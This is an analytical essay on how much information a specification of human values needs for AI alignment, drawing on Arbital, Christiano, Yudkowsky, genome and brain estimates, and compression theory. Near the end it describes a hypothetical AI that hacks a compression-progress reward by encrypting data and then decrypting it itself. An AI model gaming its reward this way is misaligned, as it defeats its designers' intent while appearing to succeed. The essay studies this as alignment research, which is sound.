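Arbital's article on complexity of value restricts its thesis to direct specifications: "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". In reply to a reader's question, the author explained that a meta solution adds a level of indirection instead of hard-coding one true goal. Examples included an AI that learns values from labelled data and asks about ambiguous cases, and an AI that works out what people mean by their instructions. The thesis concerns an AI whose goals must be complete when its designers finish it, so that it doesn't need to learn anything more from people.

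The definition of K allows indirect programs, and a goal's shortest program may well be one. A claim about the complexity of values therefore needs the "non-meta" condition if it is about direct specifications.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a well-known indirect specification called coherent extrapolated volition. In Arbital's summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an advanced AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act on these extrapolated wishes only to the extent that most people's agreed. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds the condition that people "had grown up farther together". Each version takes only a few lines of English, but neither is a program. Until somebody defines "would want" and "grown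 up farther together" well enough for a machine to compute them, the length of the text gives no upper bound on K.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to supply the missing precision. He didn't consider his proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. To his knowledge, though, it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, his shorter account, and the discussion that follows it describe a definition with four parts:

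1. Record data about one person's brain, and let H be the model of the person that a brute-force search finds to explain the data.
2. Define T, an ideal computer with unlimited speed and memory.
3. Let H use T for as long as it takes to work out what is good. The simulated person could begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues.
4. Adopt the values that H finally settles on. In one version the process outputs a single number, and the AI tries to make that number as large as possible.

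The text is short because it points to a person and doesn't list what the person values. The instructions for the search and the ideal computer might take a few thousand bits. But in a self-contained program the recordings count as well. Call them D. If a fixed search, with a time limit so that it is sure to end, turns D into H, then

K(H) ≤ K(D) + c.

The recordings must therefore contain at least as much information as the model of the person, up to a constant. An AI that could examine the person directly would need only directions for finding them, but then the person counts as something the recipient already has. The final utility function may contain much less information than H, since much of what happens in a brain has little to do with values.

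Critics have objected that the proposal moves the difficult part elsewhere. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* argues that it leaves the extrapolation to simulated people. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) argues that decisions about the simulation are implicitly ethical decisions. For example, hunger makes people less charitable and less able to think clearly, which is a reason to leave it out of the model. But the capacity to suffer also seems to underlie empathy, which is a reason to keep hunger in. Someone must also decide how long the simulation runs. A few dozen bits could record the running time, yet a different choice might change the resulting values completely.

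Christiano later described another indirect definition, humans consulting HCH, in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in the same way. In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, he says it is easy to specify precisely but "pretty problematic" as a model of a person's enlightened judgement.

Someone who wants to know how much a designer has to write should measure the indirect text. A direct specification is more relevant to whether a designer could write human values down and check them before starting the machine. The thesis that values are complex explicitly excludes solutions like Christiano's short text, so the text doesn't refute the thesis, and the thesis doesn't imply that a designer must write a long program.

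### How close is close enough

An exact description of someone's values would reproduce every accident of taste, and hardly anyone needs that. Arbital's thesis requires only that running the AI achieves enough of the possible value, with 90 per cent and even 20 per cent as sample thresholds. Let U be the exact utility function and let G be the set of all specifications that are good enough when judged by U. The relevant quantity is

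K_G(U) = the minimum of K(V) over all V in G.

This minimum is at most K(U), because U belongs to G, and a more lenient standard never raises it. One short program for a good-enough V gives an upper bound. A lower bound is harder to support than it would be for U alone, because it requires ruling out short programs for every member of G.

A description of a goal can be good enough without being exact. Arbital's definition of diamond wrongly counts one of the five carbon atoms in each molecule of neopentane, a flammable gas, because that atom is bonded to the other four. But nearly all the atoms in a real diamond count, so an AI maximizing the number of counted atoms would have no reason to make neopentane, and the mistake would probably be harmless.

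How much tolerance shortens a specification depends on how one measures closeness. For a patternless goal that sorts a billion outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, the exact table has a billion bits. If a specification may misclassify one outcome in ten, nearly all such goals still need about 530 million bits. If the AI only has to reach one acceptable outcome, a program can name that outcome in at most 30 bits. Arbital's standard is of this more lenient kind, since it concerns the value the AI achieves. However, naming an outcome works only if the designer knows in advance what the AI will be able to bring about. A goal for unforeseen circumstances has to judge many possible outcomes correctly, which requires more of the table.

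### A complex goal can have a simple best outcome

The complexity of a goal is also different from the complexity of the world it would lead to. If a finite set of outcomes is available, a program can calculate the utility of each and print the best, so

K(best outcome) ≤ K(set of outcomes) + K(U) + c.

A simple goal can therefore produce a result that looks intricate but has low Kolmogorov complexity. A perfectly played game of Go might baffle human experts, but a short program could in principle compute it from the rules and the aim of winning.

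The inequality gives no lower bound on the complexity of the best outcome. The computer engineer Wei Dai illustrated this with an alien who has all the values of a typical human, plus an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with matter that experiences intense pleasure. While the alien can't satisfy that desire, it behaves much like anyone else. If an AI with the alien's values took control of the universe, it would make the universe very uniform, even though those values are no less complex than a human's.

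Dai suggested that people might resemble the alien to some extent. Most human desires are easy to satisfy, and only a few may keep growing in importance when an agent has the resources of a galaxy. A specification of just those few might then be much shorter than U and still achieve nearly all the possible value. This works only if the omitted values don't multiply the ones that remain. Suppose comfort can add at most 10 points and the number of happy lives can add a trillion. Leaving comfort out of the sum loses almost nothing. But if the total is comfort multiplied by the number of lives, an AI that ignores comfort could reduce the total to zero.

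### How long the program may run

K sets no limit on running time. In an extreme example from Arbital, a Turing machine with 100 states could re-run evolutionary histories, create a hundred billion intelligent species, pick out one similar to humanity and adopt its values. With two tape symbols, the machine's table of instructions takes about 1,700 bits, so if such a machine exists, human values have very low complexity in the strict sense. But nobody could use it, because it would need an absurd amount of computation. It would also create and discard vast numbers of minds, which the article describes as morally unacceptable. The article therefore counts only specifications that developers could acceptably use in practice.

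Resource-bounded complexity, which limits time and memory, would also exclude such a machine, but sensible limits will change as computers improve. Unlimited computation gives a cleaner definition but lets in programs that no one could ever run. Christiano's proposal requires something in between. The AI can act on well-founded guesses about how the centuries of reflection would end, so it doesn't have to run them. Christiano takes a similar approach in Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering*, where he defines "the user" by examples and a rule for learning from them. He acknowledges that this doesn't give an efficient way to find the model. In the discussion of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a commenter worried that an AI might have to carry out the computation after all and use up the universe's resources.

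Another commenter tested the idea by replacing the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of the data that is practically impossible to reverse. The definition would begin with a brute-force search for the recordings that match the hash. By the counting bound, the hash can't be much shorter than K(D) if the search is to recover D, so the substitution removes redundancy from the recordings but no information. Both versions define the same goal, but an AI might be able to work out from the recordings that the person would condemn torture, and it couldn't learn this from the hash. Someone replied that the AI could ask people or borrow their understanding of one another, but then the useful information would come from outside the definition.

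*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's U with the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but far too large to find by counting. Mathematicians can still estimate it using the prime number theorem, which approximates the number of primes below N as N divided by its natural logarithm. For this N, the estimate is accurate to about one part in 10^30. Nobody has a comparable theorem about what a person would conclude after centuries of thought.

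## Upper bounds from genomes, brains and books

Christiano's brain recordings are a container, in the sense of a finite object from which a program could in principle extract a person's values. Every container gives an upper bound on the length of a value specification, and at this scale upper bounds are the only kind anyone can prove. If y is the container and v the values, the inequality for conditional complexity gives

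K(v) ≤ K(y) + K(v|y) + c.

Biologists and psychologists have estimated the information content of several containers, which helps with the first term. Most of the doubtful assumptions concern the second term, the instructions for extracting the values from the container.

### The genome

Biologists have measured the genome, the complete DNA a person inherits, more exactly than any other container. DNA is made up of four chemical bases, so each base takes two bits. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first gapless sequence in 2022, and *The complete sequence of a human genome* gives its length as 3,054,815,472 bases, or 764 megabytes, not counting a short piece outside the cell nucleus. The cells they sequenced had no Y chromosome, which would add about 15 megabytes. A common round figure is 3.1 billion bases, or 775 megabytes. People carry two copies of the genome, one from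 each parent, but the copies are so alike that the second adds little information once the first is given.

Compression shortens the genome sequence by less than a third. In *JARVIS3*, Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024) reduced the complete genome to about 539 megabytes, or 1.4 bits per base, then the best result on a public benchmark. Repetitive DNA makes up 53.9 per cent of the sequence, according to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*. It doesn't compress further because many of the repeats are old copies that have since mutated, and a compressor has to record every difference.

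*DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* reports 1.47 bits per base, fourth on the same benchmark, from a small neural network trained on the DNA of several species. That would make a file of about 560 megabytes. A self-contained program would also have to include the network, which has on the order of a hundred million weights, so the upper bound from this method is larger than the file size.

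Much of the genome may have no bearing on values. In *GeneZip*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues put the coding regions, which encode proteins, at about 2 per cent of the genome and describe most of the rest as comparatively sparse in information. Two per cent of 764 megabytes is about 15 megabytes. But some of the remaining DNA controls when and where genes are active, and nobody knows exactly which bases could be deleted without changing the person. So 15 megabytes is a guess at where the bound might end up, whereas 539 megabytes is the size of an actual file.

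A forum user in 2025 compared the genome with Microsoft Word, which takes up more storage. The comparison gives a sense of the genome's size, but it doesn't show that a word processor is more complex than a person, because nobody has tried to make Word's code as short as possible. That code also doesn't contain the documents people have written with it.

### What the genome leaves out

An adult's brain has a similar relation to the genome, because it also depends on what happened to the person. A program that starts from DNA must include or generate everything else that development uses:

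K(v) ≤ K(genome) + K(cell and chemistry) + K(environment) + K(extraction) + c.

Parts of this take little information to specify. The genetic code, for example, assigns one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal to each of 64 three-letter words, which takes under 300 bits. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a LessWrong post, puts the total on the order of 10 gigabytes, counting the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to support farming, some basic biochemistry, and data about Earth's climate and chemical elements. Most of that is presumably the crop genomes, which seem unnecessary, since a simulation could supply people with food directly.

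A sufficiently powerful computer could then simulate people and whole societies for as long as it took to learn what they value. The author assumes a machine that can simulate every atom in a human body at reasonable speed, though less detail would probably be enough. The author limits the bound to values that don't depend on social context, and says history and culture would add to it.

A baby born 20,000 years ago had nearly the same genome as a baby born today, but the two would have grown up to approve of different things, and the genome can't account for that difference. It arguably still specifies what the two babies had in common, which is the dispositions that turn an upbringing into a set of values. Identical twins who grow up apart still look very alike, so inherited information can fix a great deal across different surroundings, although experience shapes brains more than it shapes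 faces.

The reply is sound, but it makes the bound apply to whatever generates human values and leaves open how long the values themselves are. If the values of any human society would be acceptable, the simulated people could develop their own culture, and the genome bound would be nearly complete. The values of present-day people would also require information about whatever distinguishes our history from the simulated one.

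### A short reward function doesn't cap what people learn

The same distinction applies to arguments that start from something even smaller than the genome. On one view of the brain, a fairly simple innate reward function trains a general learning system, much as engineers train a neural network. Suppose the reward function would fill 5,000 lines of code at 50 bytes a line. That is 250 kilobytes, and it is tempting to conclude that human values take no more than that. But what a learner ends up with also depends on what it learned from:

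K(learned values) ≤ K(reward function) + K(learning algorithm) + K(experience) + c.

The size of the last term depends on where the experience comes from. AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed every human player of Go, learned by playing against itself. In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, the essayist Gwern estimates the size of its trained network at roughly 300 megabytes. But its games came from the rules of Go, the training program and a stream of pseudo-random numbers, all of which have short descriptions, so in principle a program thousands of times smaller could regenerate the network.

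A language model, unlike a system trained by self-play, learns from text that comes from outside. Its basic training goal, predicting the next piece of text, takes a few lines to state, but if the trained model can recite a poem, the information in the poem came from the training data. Human upbringing is more like this than like self-play, because parents, neighbours and books supply material that nobody could derive from the reward function. An upper bound on the information in learned values therefore has to include experience, or at least the part of it that leaves a lasting trace.

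### What a brain holds

Measuring an adult brain avoids the problem, because the brain already contains traces of upbringing. Gwern's essay compares two ways to measure it, which give very different results.

One way is to count the brain's parts. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's roadmap for whole brain emulation, which the essay cites, allows for 10^15 connections between neurons. At eight bytes per connection, describing one brain takes 8,000 terabytes. If a coarser model of whole groups of neurons were enough, the roadmap's figure would be 50 terabytes, whereas tracking single molecules would take more than 10^14 terabytes. The bound holds only if the chosen level of detail captures everything that affects the person's judgements.

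The other way is to test what people remember. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer measured how much people retained from reading and from looking at pictures. Concentrated reading left about 1.2 bits per second in memory. Over the waking hours of 70 years that adds up to 1.8 billion bits, and pictures gave 3.4 billion. His central estimate, which accounts for forgetting, was a net gain of 1.4 billion bits, or 175 megabytes.

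The count of connections is about 46 million times larger. Landauer suggested that the brain may devote enormous capacity to redundancy, which would help it retrieve memories and survive damage. Gwern adds that patients who lose an entire hemisphere to surgery typically recover well, and that engineers can often compress trained neural networks substantially. The count of connections may therefore be a very loose upper bound.

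Landauer's figure suggests a rough answer to the objection about culture, because culture can affect a person's values only through what it leaves in that person. If 539 megabytes cover what someone inherits and 175 megabytes cover what they have retained, the total is about 700 megabytes, culture included. This is an estimate, not a proven bound, because Landauer tested recall and recognition, and years of living among other people may shape tastes and loyalties in ways that such tests don't detect. If the amount retained were ten times larger, the total would be about 2.3 gigabytes, still far below 8,000 terabytes.

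Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi, whose estimate the essay also reports, put everything a speaker knows about a language at around 1.5 megabytes, nearly all of it for the meanings of words, including words such as "fair" and "cruel". This figure is a conditional complexity because the learner already has human senses and concepts. A machine without those senses and concepts would need more information.

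A copy of a person's brain may also not be enough to specify their values. If those values are the conclusions the person would reach after long reflection, the program needs both a copy of the person and instructions for running the reflection, which aren't in the brain. Those instructions may be short, as in Christiano's proposal.

### One more person, once the species is given

K(person | species), the information needed to specify a particular person given a description of people in general, seems to be surprisingly small. Gwern starts with the genome, where an individual differs from a reference sequence by perhaps 5 million small variants and 2,500 larger ones. One encoding stores them in about 125 megabytes, and better methods may need only a few megabytes. Commercial tests typically read about 500,000 of the common single-letter variants. Each has three possible values, so it takes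 at most 1.6 bits, and the whole set fits in 100 kilobytes.

Gwern cites twin studies of thousands of traits, in which genetic differences account for about 50 per cent of the variation on average and shared family environment for another 17 per cent. Personality questionnaires and intelligence tests yield between 1 and 100 bits, but they predict much more than their length would suggest because traits are correlated.

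Heritability is weaker support for this conclusion than it looks. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, a predictor that explains a share r of the variance saves

−½ · log(1 − r) bits.

With r at 0.5, the saving is half a bit. Recording such a trait to the nearest tenth of a standard deviation takes about 5.4 bits without any prediction, and 4.9 bits for someone who could read the trait's genetic component perfectly from the DNA. A thousand independent traits would take 5,400 bits in the first case and 4,900 in the second, both less than a kilobyte. The description is short because a thousand traits at this resolution don't contain much information, and knowing the person's genes shortens it only slightly.

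A thousand numbers might not capture somebody's values. They might record how much a person cares about loyalty, but not which people the person is loyal to. A mother who wants her daughter to flourish has a goal about one individual. Picking one person out of eight billion takes 33 bits for a reader who has a numbered list of everybody, and far more for a reader who doesn't. With the list, a few hundred such attachments would add about another kilobyte.

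People answer the same question differently on different days. Gwern argues that fluctuations with no stable cause are not a meaningful part of anyone's identity, and minimum description length would also leave them out of the model. Gwern's essay is about reconstructing a whole person. It considers test scores nowhere near enough for this and suggests adding diaries, letters and other records. A specification of someone's values should need less information, because it can omit most of their memories and skills.

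### From zookeeping manuals to a library

A simulation that starts from DNA is useful only to someone with an almost unlimited computer. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* therefore also estimates how much usable information about people one would have to give an AI of roughly human ability before trusting it with a task such as curing cancer. The estimate is an order of magnitude, using books as the unit.

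1. Zookeepers keep most animals alive, and breed many of them, with knowledge that they get largely from books. Ten 1,000-page volumes on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine come to about 100 megabytes, or a gigabyte with many illustrations.
2. A handful of good books on parenting, about 10 megabytes, can make a noticeable difference to how well parents do. The author allows ten times as much for everything parents learn, which is again 100 megabytes.
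3. For a generous estimate, the author takes a hundred large volumes on each of a hundred subjects, from medicine to sociology. They come to about 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte with illustrations.

The result is a range from 10^8 to 10^12 bytes, which would fit on a USB stick.

The byte counts are somewhat high. A 1,000-page book with 3,000 characters a page has 3 million characters, so the twenty volumes for the zoo contain 60 million. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit per character, and practical compressors get down to about two. The twenty volumes would shrink to between 8 and 15 megabytes, and the 10,000 volumes of the library to between 4 and 8 gigabytes. Without pictures, the estimates range from about 10^7 to a little under 10^10 bytes. The author mentions compression but sets it aside as a factor of less than ten, which is fair for an estimate that already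 spans a factor of ten thousand.

The parenting step is less secure. Multiplying by ten is a guess, and the author leaves out instinct partly because people with bad parents often become bad parents themselves. But parents pass on genes as well as examples, and in the twin studies genes account for about three times as much variation as the shared family environment. Those studies also can't detect instincts that all parents have, because those instincts don't vary. Instinct could therefore contribute much more than the books, and an AI would not inherit it.

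The post partly makes up for this. Humans are good at imagining how other humans will react, so the author gives the AI a future language model that it can ask how people would feel about a proposed change. The author doesn't count the model's information toward the total, since people will build such models anyway. This makes the estimate a conditional complexity, K(v | language model and other existing text). Counting the library's full text is then an overestimate. If the AI already has access to the books, a list of 10,000 titles at 100 bytes each takes one megabyte. The author suggests supplying such a list, along with some means of translating the texts into the AI's own terms.

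The estimate also uses a low standard. Zoo animals often don't have very good lives, and the author accepts a comparable result for people as a starting point. It would be better than extinction, and people, unlike pandas, can explain what is wrong. The books are enough only if the AI already wants to look after people and to learn how to do it better, since reading a zookeeping manual doesn't make someone care about the animals.

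The range therefore estimates what an AI would need at the start in order to learn the rest of human values, and does not bound their complexity. The author expects that a final model of human values in any useful format "might be truly vast". The lower figure isn't a minimum either, since nobody has shown that a shorter text would fail. The author also asks how much of the information could be wrong without disaster, which is a question about fragility rather than length.

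### Physics plus an address

If computation costs nothing, even the genome may be an extravagant way to specify human values. Genomes are the product of physical processes, and the known laws of physics take perhaps a few pages, together with a couple of dozen measured constants. A program could simulate the universe from its beginning, find the Earth and read off the values of the people there. It would need

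K(v) ≤ K(laws and starting state) + K(address) + K(extraction) + c.

The address is easy to forget, but Hutter (2009) argues in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that a theory of the universe is complete only if it also says where the observer is. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) states his rule as minimising the combined length of the theory and the instructions for locating the observer in the world it describes. Hutter's reason is that theories have postulated ever larger worlds, and that beyond some point a larger world makes a theory predict less.

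The length of a description has to include both the program and any information needed to locate the specification in the program's output. For example, a very short program can print every finite string in turn, so a complete specification of human values appears somewhere in its output. But if that specification has no description shorter than a million bits, its position in the list is a number that takes about a million bits to write.

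In an ordinary universe, specifying a position takes few bits. The observable universe has a volume of roughly 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and an age of about 4 × 10^17 seconds, so picking out one cubic metre at one second takes about 330 bits. Specifying our history may take far more. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, many physical events have random outcomes, and some of these determine which mutations occur. A program must either contain those outcomes or compute every possible history and specify which one is ours. Either way, each fair, independent choice between two outcomes adds one bit. If our exact history depended on ten billion such choices, the address would be longer than the genome.

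However, a value specification can use any history that leads to values close enough to ours, not just our own history. Arbital's hypothetical 100-state machine, which reruns evolution, relies on this. Picking one of its hundred billion species takes only 37 bits, so if about one evolved species in a hundred billion has suitable values, the total could be a few thousand bits. Nobody knows whether the true proportion is anything like that.

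This bound also differs in kind from the others, because it gives a reason to suspect that K(v) is small without supplying a program. Compressed genomes exist as files, but nobody has written the evolutionary program, and the only obvious way to find the right 37 bits would be to run the simulations and inspect the species. Even if K(v) is small, that wouldn't refute Arbital's thesis, which concerns only specifications that are "reliably knowable".

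A fixed limit on time and memory would exclude the program, but Levin's measure, which adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length, would not. If the program is 2,000 bits long and runs for 10^120 steps, the running time adds only about 400 bits, for a total of about 2,400. The compressed genome is 4.3 billion bits long before the running time of its own simulation is counted.

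### The bounds side by side

Allowing more computation generally shortens the description. The books are an exception. They are short and take little computation to use, but only because the reader supplies most of what is needed.

| Container | Size | Main assumption | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics plus an address | Perhaps a few thousand bits (no one has written the program) | Physics starts from a simple state, and enough histories lead to values like ours | A rerun of cosmic and evolutionary history |
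| Genome | 764 megabytes raw, 539 compressed | Shared dispositions are enough, and the cell and environment add little | Detailed simulation of people and societies |
| Genome plus a lifetime's memory | About 700 megabytes (an estimate) | Memory tests capture all the learning that affects values | The same simulation, with the memories built in |
| One more person, given the species | About a kilobyte for traits and attachments, up to 125 megabytes for genetic differences | A person's values differ from the typical ones in a limited number of ways | Whatever the description of the species needs |
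| Brain emulation | 8,000 terabytes | Neurons and their connections capture everything relevant | Simulation of 10^15 connections |
| Books | 10^8 to 10^12 bytes | The reader has a language model, wants to help and can keep learning | A reader of roughly human ability |

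## The case that human values have no short description

Genomes, brains and books give upper bounds on the length of a value specification, but Chaitin's theorem implies that nobody will prove a large lower bound. People who believe that human values have no short description argue instead from examples, failed attempts to summarize those values, the way human motives evolved and the rarity of short programs. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

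### A rescue wish and its patches

The usual example comes from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump that has no mind but contains a tiny time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the device keeps resetting time until that outcome occurs. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent of the time, the odds on a fair coin shift from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. By giving better outcomes a lower chance of a reset, the user can push events towards the best attainable result without knowing what it is. The reset probabilities work like a utility function.

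The user in the story is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is trapped inside. The device doesn't take instructions in English, but it can scan the area and match patterns. The user holds up a photograph of her and scores outcomes higher the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The device has a button for users who regret a result, and every wish gives a very low score to outcomes in which someone presses it, but a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button.

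If the user also rules out explosions, the mother could fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Yudkowsky drafts a longer wish that excludes crumbling walls and a rescue worker who carries out her body after the fire, but the wish is obviously still incomplete.

The user wanted her to live. That condition rules out both deaths but allows her to survive with terrible burns, so her health and state of mind matter too. Yudkowsky then asks whether her rescue would be worth the life of the family dog or a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether it matters if she has only eighteen months to live anyway. He argues that because a brain is finite, all the judgements a person would make have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, but it need not be small. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In a 2024 note he adds that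 the claim is about what a machine would have to want, not what it could understand.

The growing list of patches is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky compares it to teaching a machine arithmetic by entering one sum at a time. That list would also never end, yet a very short program can do addition. The comparison shows that a list of cases is the wrong form for a goal, but not how long the right form would be. Many of the patches were needed only because distance from a building was such a poor starting point.

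The questions about the dog and the fugue are better evidence, because "she survives" doesn't answer them and the answer to one doesn't seem to settle the next. But an independent yes-or-no answer adds only one bit. A thousand such answers fit in 125 bytes, and a megabyte holds eight million. If a description of human values is that long, the length must come from a huge number of finer judgements or from the definitions of terms such as "alive" and "person". Almost any goal that concerns people would need those definitions, including goals most people would find horrible.

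### Intrinsic complexity and incompressibility

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), and he and others set out the thesis in Arbital's article on the complexity of value, last updated in April 2016. The thesis presupposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI can be highly intelligent and still pursue almost any goal. If intelligence alone made an AI do the right thing, nobody would have to specify what that was. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't determine how long the specification must be, and the right goal might take little more code than the goal of making diamonds.

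Arbital therefore adds further propositions. One, the fragility of value, concerns the cost of small errors. The other two concern length:

- **Intrinsic complexity:** what people want AIs to achieve comprises many independent facts, and no single simple rule generates them.
- **Incompressibility:** attempts to reduce these values to a simple principle fail, and no simple instruction happens to produce highly valuable outcomes either.

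The two claims overlap, since a simple rule that generated all the facts would be a successful reduction. Incompressibility adds the claim about instructions that merely happen to work. If U is the exact utility function and K_G(U) is the length of the shortest specification that is good enough, intrinsic complexity is the claim that K(U) is large, and incompressibility is the claim that K_G(U) is large as well. K_G(U) is never greater than K(U), so the second claim implies the first, but the first doesn't imply the second. For example, Wei Dai's alien had all the values of a typical human, yet a specification of its one overriding desire would have captured nearly everything it cared about. Evidence that people care about many things therefore supports only the first claim, while how much a designer has to write depends on whether the second is true.

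Arbital illustrates intrinsic complexity with what it calls "a very bad example" that may still help. Designers ask an AI for worthwhile happiness. It proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When they object, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person inside a convincing simulation. The designers explain that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the designers' replies adds information that the AI couldn't have worked out from the previous ones.

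Arbital considers this specification at least as hard to write by hand as a rule for recognising pictures of cats, which it treats as impossible to write that way. But the difficulty of writing a specification is poor evidence that it is long, because a short program can be very hard to find, as it was for the transformers trained to tell whether the number of ones was odd or even.

### Frankena's list and the failed reductions

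Arbital's main evidence is Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which it says would not fit in one page of Python code. A page with fifty lines of fifty characters holds 2,500 bytes, or 20,000 bits, which is small next to the hundreds of megabytes in a genome. The diamond goal might not fit on a page either, if the code also had to include instructions for finding a carbon nucleus in a physical description of the world. Many goals that nobody would call complex may therefore also need more than a page.

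The variety of Frankena's list also doesn't show that human values have no short description, because an equally varied list can have a short rule behind it. Human reasoning skills include finding fruit trees, avoiding poisonous snakes and working out who is plotting against whom. Arbital itself argues that these skills have a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. That core was general enough for people to go on to explain the motion of the planets. The case for complexity therefore depends on showing that Frankena's list has no such rule behind it.

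Arbital's method for testing a proposed reduction of one value to another is to look for a third alternative, a way to achieve the second value without the first. For example, someone might claim that people want freedom only because it makes them happy. An AI with little power might increase freedom in order to increase happiness. A very powerful AI whose only goal was happiness could do better by creating a huge number of brains fixed at maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. If that result seems terrible, freedom was more than a means to happiness. The method is a good way to find out what people want when they think about extreme cases, but it depends on the assumption that their reactions to those cases are reliable, which a defender of the reduction will deny.

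Arbital counts as failures the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all human value to pleasure and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce it to better compression of sensory information.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, actually claims less. He describes an observer that stores everything it senses, keeps looking for shorter encodings of the record, and receives an internal reward for every bit it saves. Data is beautiful to this observer if it needs few bits to encode, and interesting while that number is still falling. Formally,

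I(D, t) ∝ the rate at which the beauty of the data D increases at time t.

An observer soon gets bored with a dark room, because there is nothing left to compress, and with white noise, because it can't be compressed. Schmidhuber uses this idea to explain aspects of curiosity, art, science and jokes. But he excludes the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, or of a song that recalls a first kiss. He also writes that the real goal of many cognitive systems is to solve problems that come from outside. Because the paper explains only one group of motives, it can't be cited as a failed attempt to reduce all of them.

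Schmidhuber apparently went further in a lecture and proposed compression progress as the goal to give an AI, according to *AI Alignment*, the text of a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky objected from the audience that such an AI could encrypt a regular stream of digits and then reveal the key to itself. A million encrypted 1s look like coin tosses, so the AI at first needs about a million bits to store them. With the key, it needs perhaps a few thousand, for the key and the decryption program. It collects a reward for nearly a million saved bits and starts again with a new key. The Kolmogorov complexity of the encrypted stream was low from the start, because a short program containing the key could have generated it, so the AI would be earning its reward by finding a pattern it had hidden itself. This simple instruction sounds promising but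 clearly has a worthless optimum, which supports the second half of the incompressibility claim.

In a related proposal, *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye treat organised complexity as valuable in itself. They want an ethics that any intelligent being could adopt, including machines and extraterrestrials. They start by observing that people value living things, books and works of art, which have many finely adjusted parts. An elaborate instrument of torture also has such parts, so their principle would need a further condition to exclude it.

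Failures like these are decent evidence that no familiar one-sentence principle matches people's considered judgements, but very weak evidence about principles a hundred times longer. Philosophers have suggested perhaps a few hundred general principles, most of which fit in a sentence. For a reader of English, a twenty-word sentence contains one or two hundred bits. About 2^20,000 possible programs would fit on the page of Python, and hardly anyone has tried to write a serious candidate of that length.

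### Why evolution would leave many drives

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explains why humans should be expected to have many motives. Natural selection favours a gene only to the extent that it leaves copies of itself, including copies in the bodies of relatives. An engineer might have built animals that wanted only to spread their genes. These animals would eat because they knew starving prevents reproduction, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became harmful.

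Evolution had no way to build an animal that pursued reproductive fitness directly. Early brains couldn't work out that eating fatty food in autumn would lead to survival in winter and offspring the next year, and humans have understood natural selection for less than two centuries. Animals instead evolved rewards for things close at hand that tended to go with reproduction, such as sweet food, sex, nests and allies. When human ancestors became able to plan ahead, they used the ability to get more of the rewards they already had. Evolution modifies what exists, so the old rewards remained. People now eat chocolate and use contraception, and selection for the single criterion of fitness has produced what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

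This is a good reason to expect many separate drives with no common purpose inside the mind, but it supports a description of moderate length more than a vast one. A thousand innate drives at 200 bytes each would take 200 kilobytes, which is eighty pages of Python but less than a thousandth of the size of a compressed genome. The thousand is only a figure of speech, though, and whatever people learn to value during their lives would add to the total.

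A complicated history also doesn't guarantee high Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program might be able to rerun it. The evolutionary argument therefore needs an extra premise, either that computing time is limited or that many chance events affected what people value. Both premises seem reasonable.

People can have a drive without valuing what it aims at. Many people would gladly lose their craving for sugar or their suspicion of strangers. If a specification of human values should leave out drives like these, an evolutionary explanation of why people have so many drives doesn't show how many belong in the specification.

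### Do values resemble a random string?

Arbital also gives a general reason to expect every reduction to fail, which is that most strings don't compress. Arbital states that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can shrink to 990 bytes. The statement is true but far too weak, because 1 in 1,024 is the bound for saving ten bits, and ten bytes are 80 bits. There are 2^7,921 − 1 programs of up to 7,920 bits and 2^8,000 strings of 1,000 bytes. The proportion that shrinks to 990 bytes is therefore below

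2^7,921 / 2^8,000 = 2^−79,

or about one in 600 billion trillion. For a reduction to ten bytes, the bound is 2^−7,919.

These figures apply to strings drawn at random with equal probability, so they don't show that a simple theory of value is hopeless. The first 8,000 binary digits of π look random, but a short program prints them. A good compressor reduces English text to about a quarter of its size, which saves 6,000 bits on a 1,000-byte passage. Fewer than one random string in 2^5,999 can be compressed that much, but English text routinely can be, because it isn't produced by drawing strings at random.

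The example's length of a thousand bytes, or about 170 words, is also odd. If 170 words could specify human values exactly, most people would call those values simple.

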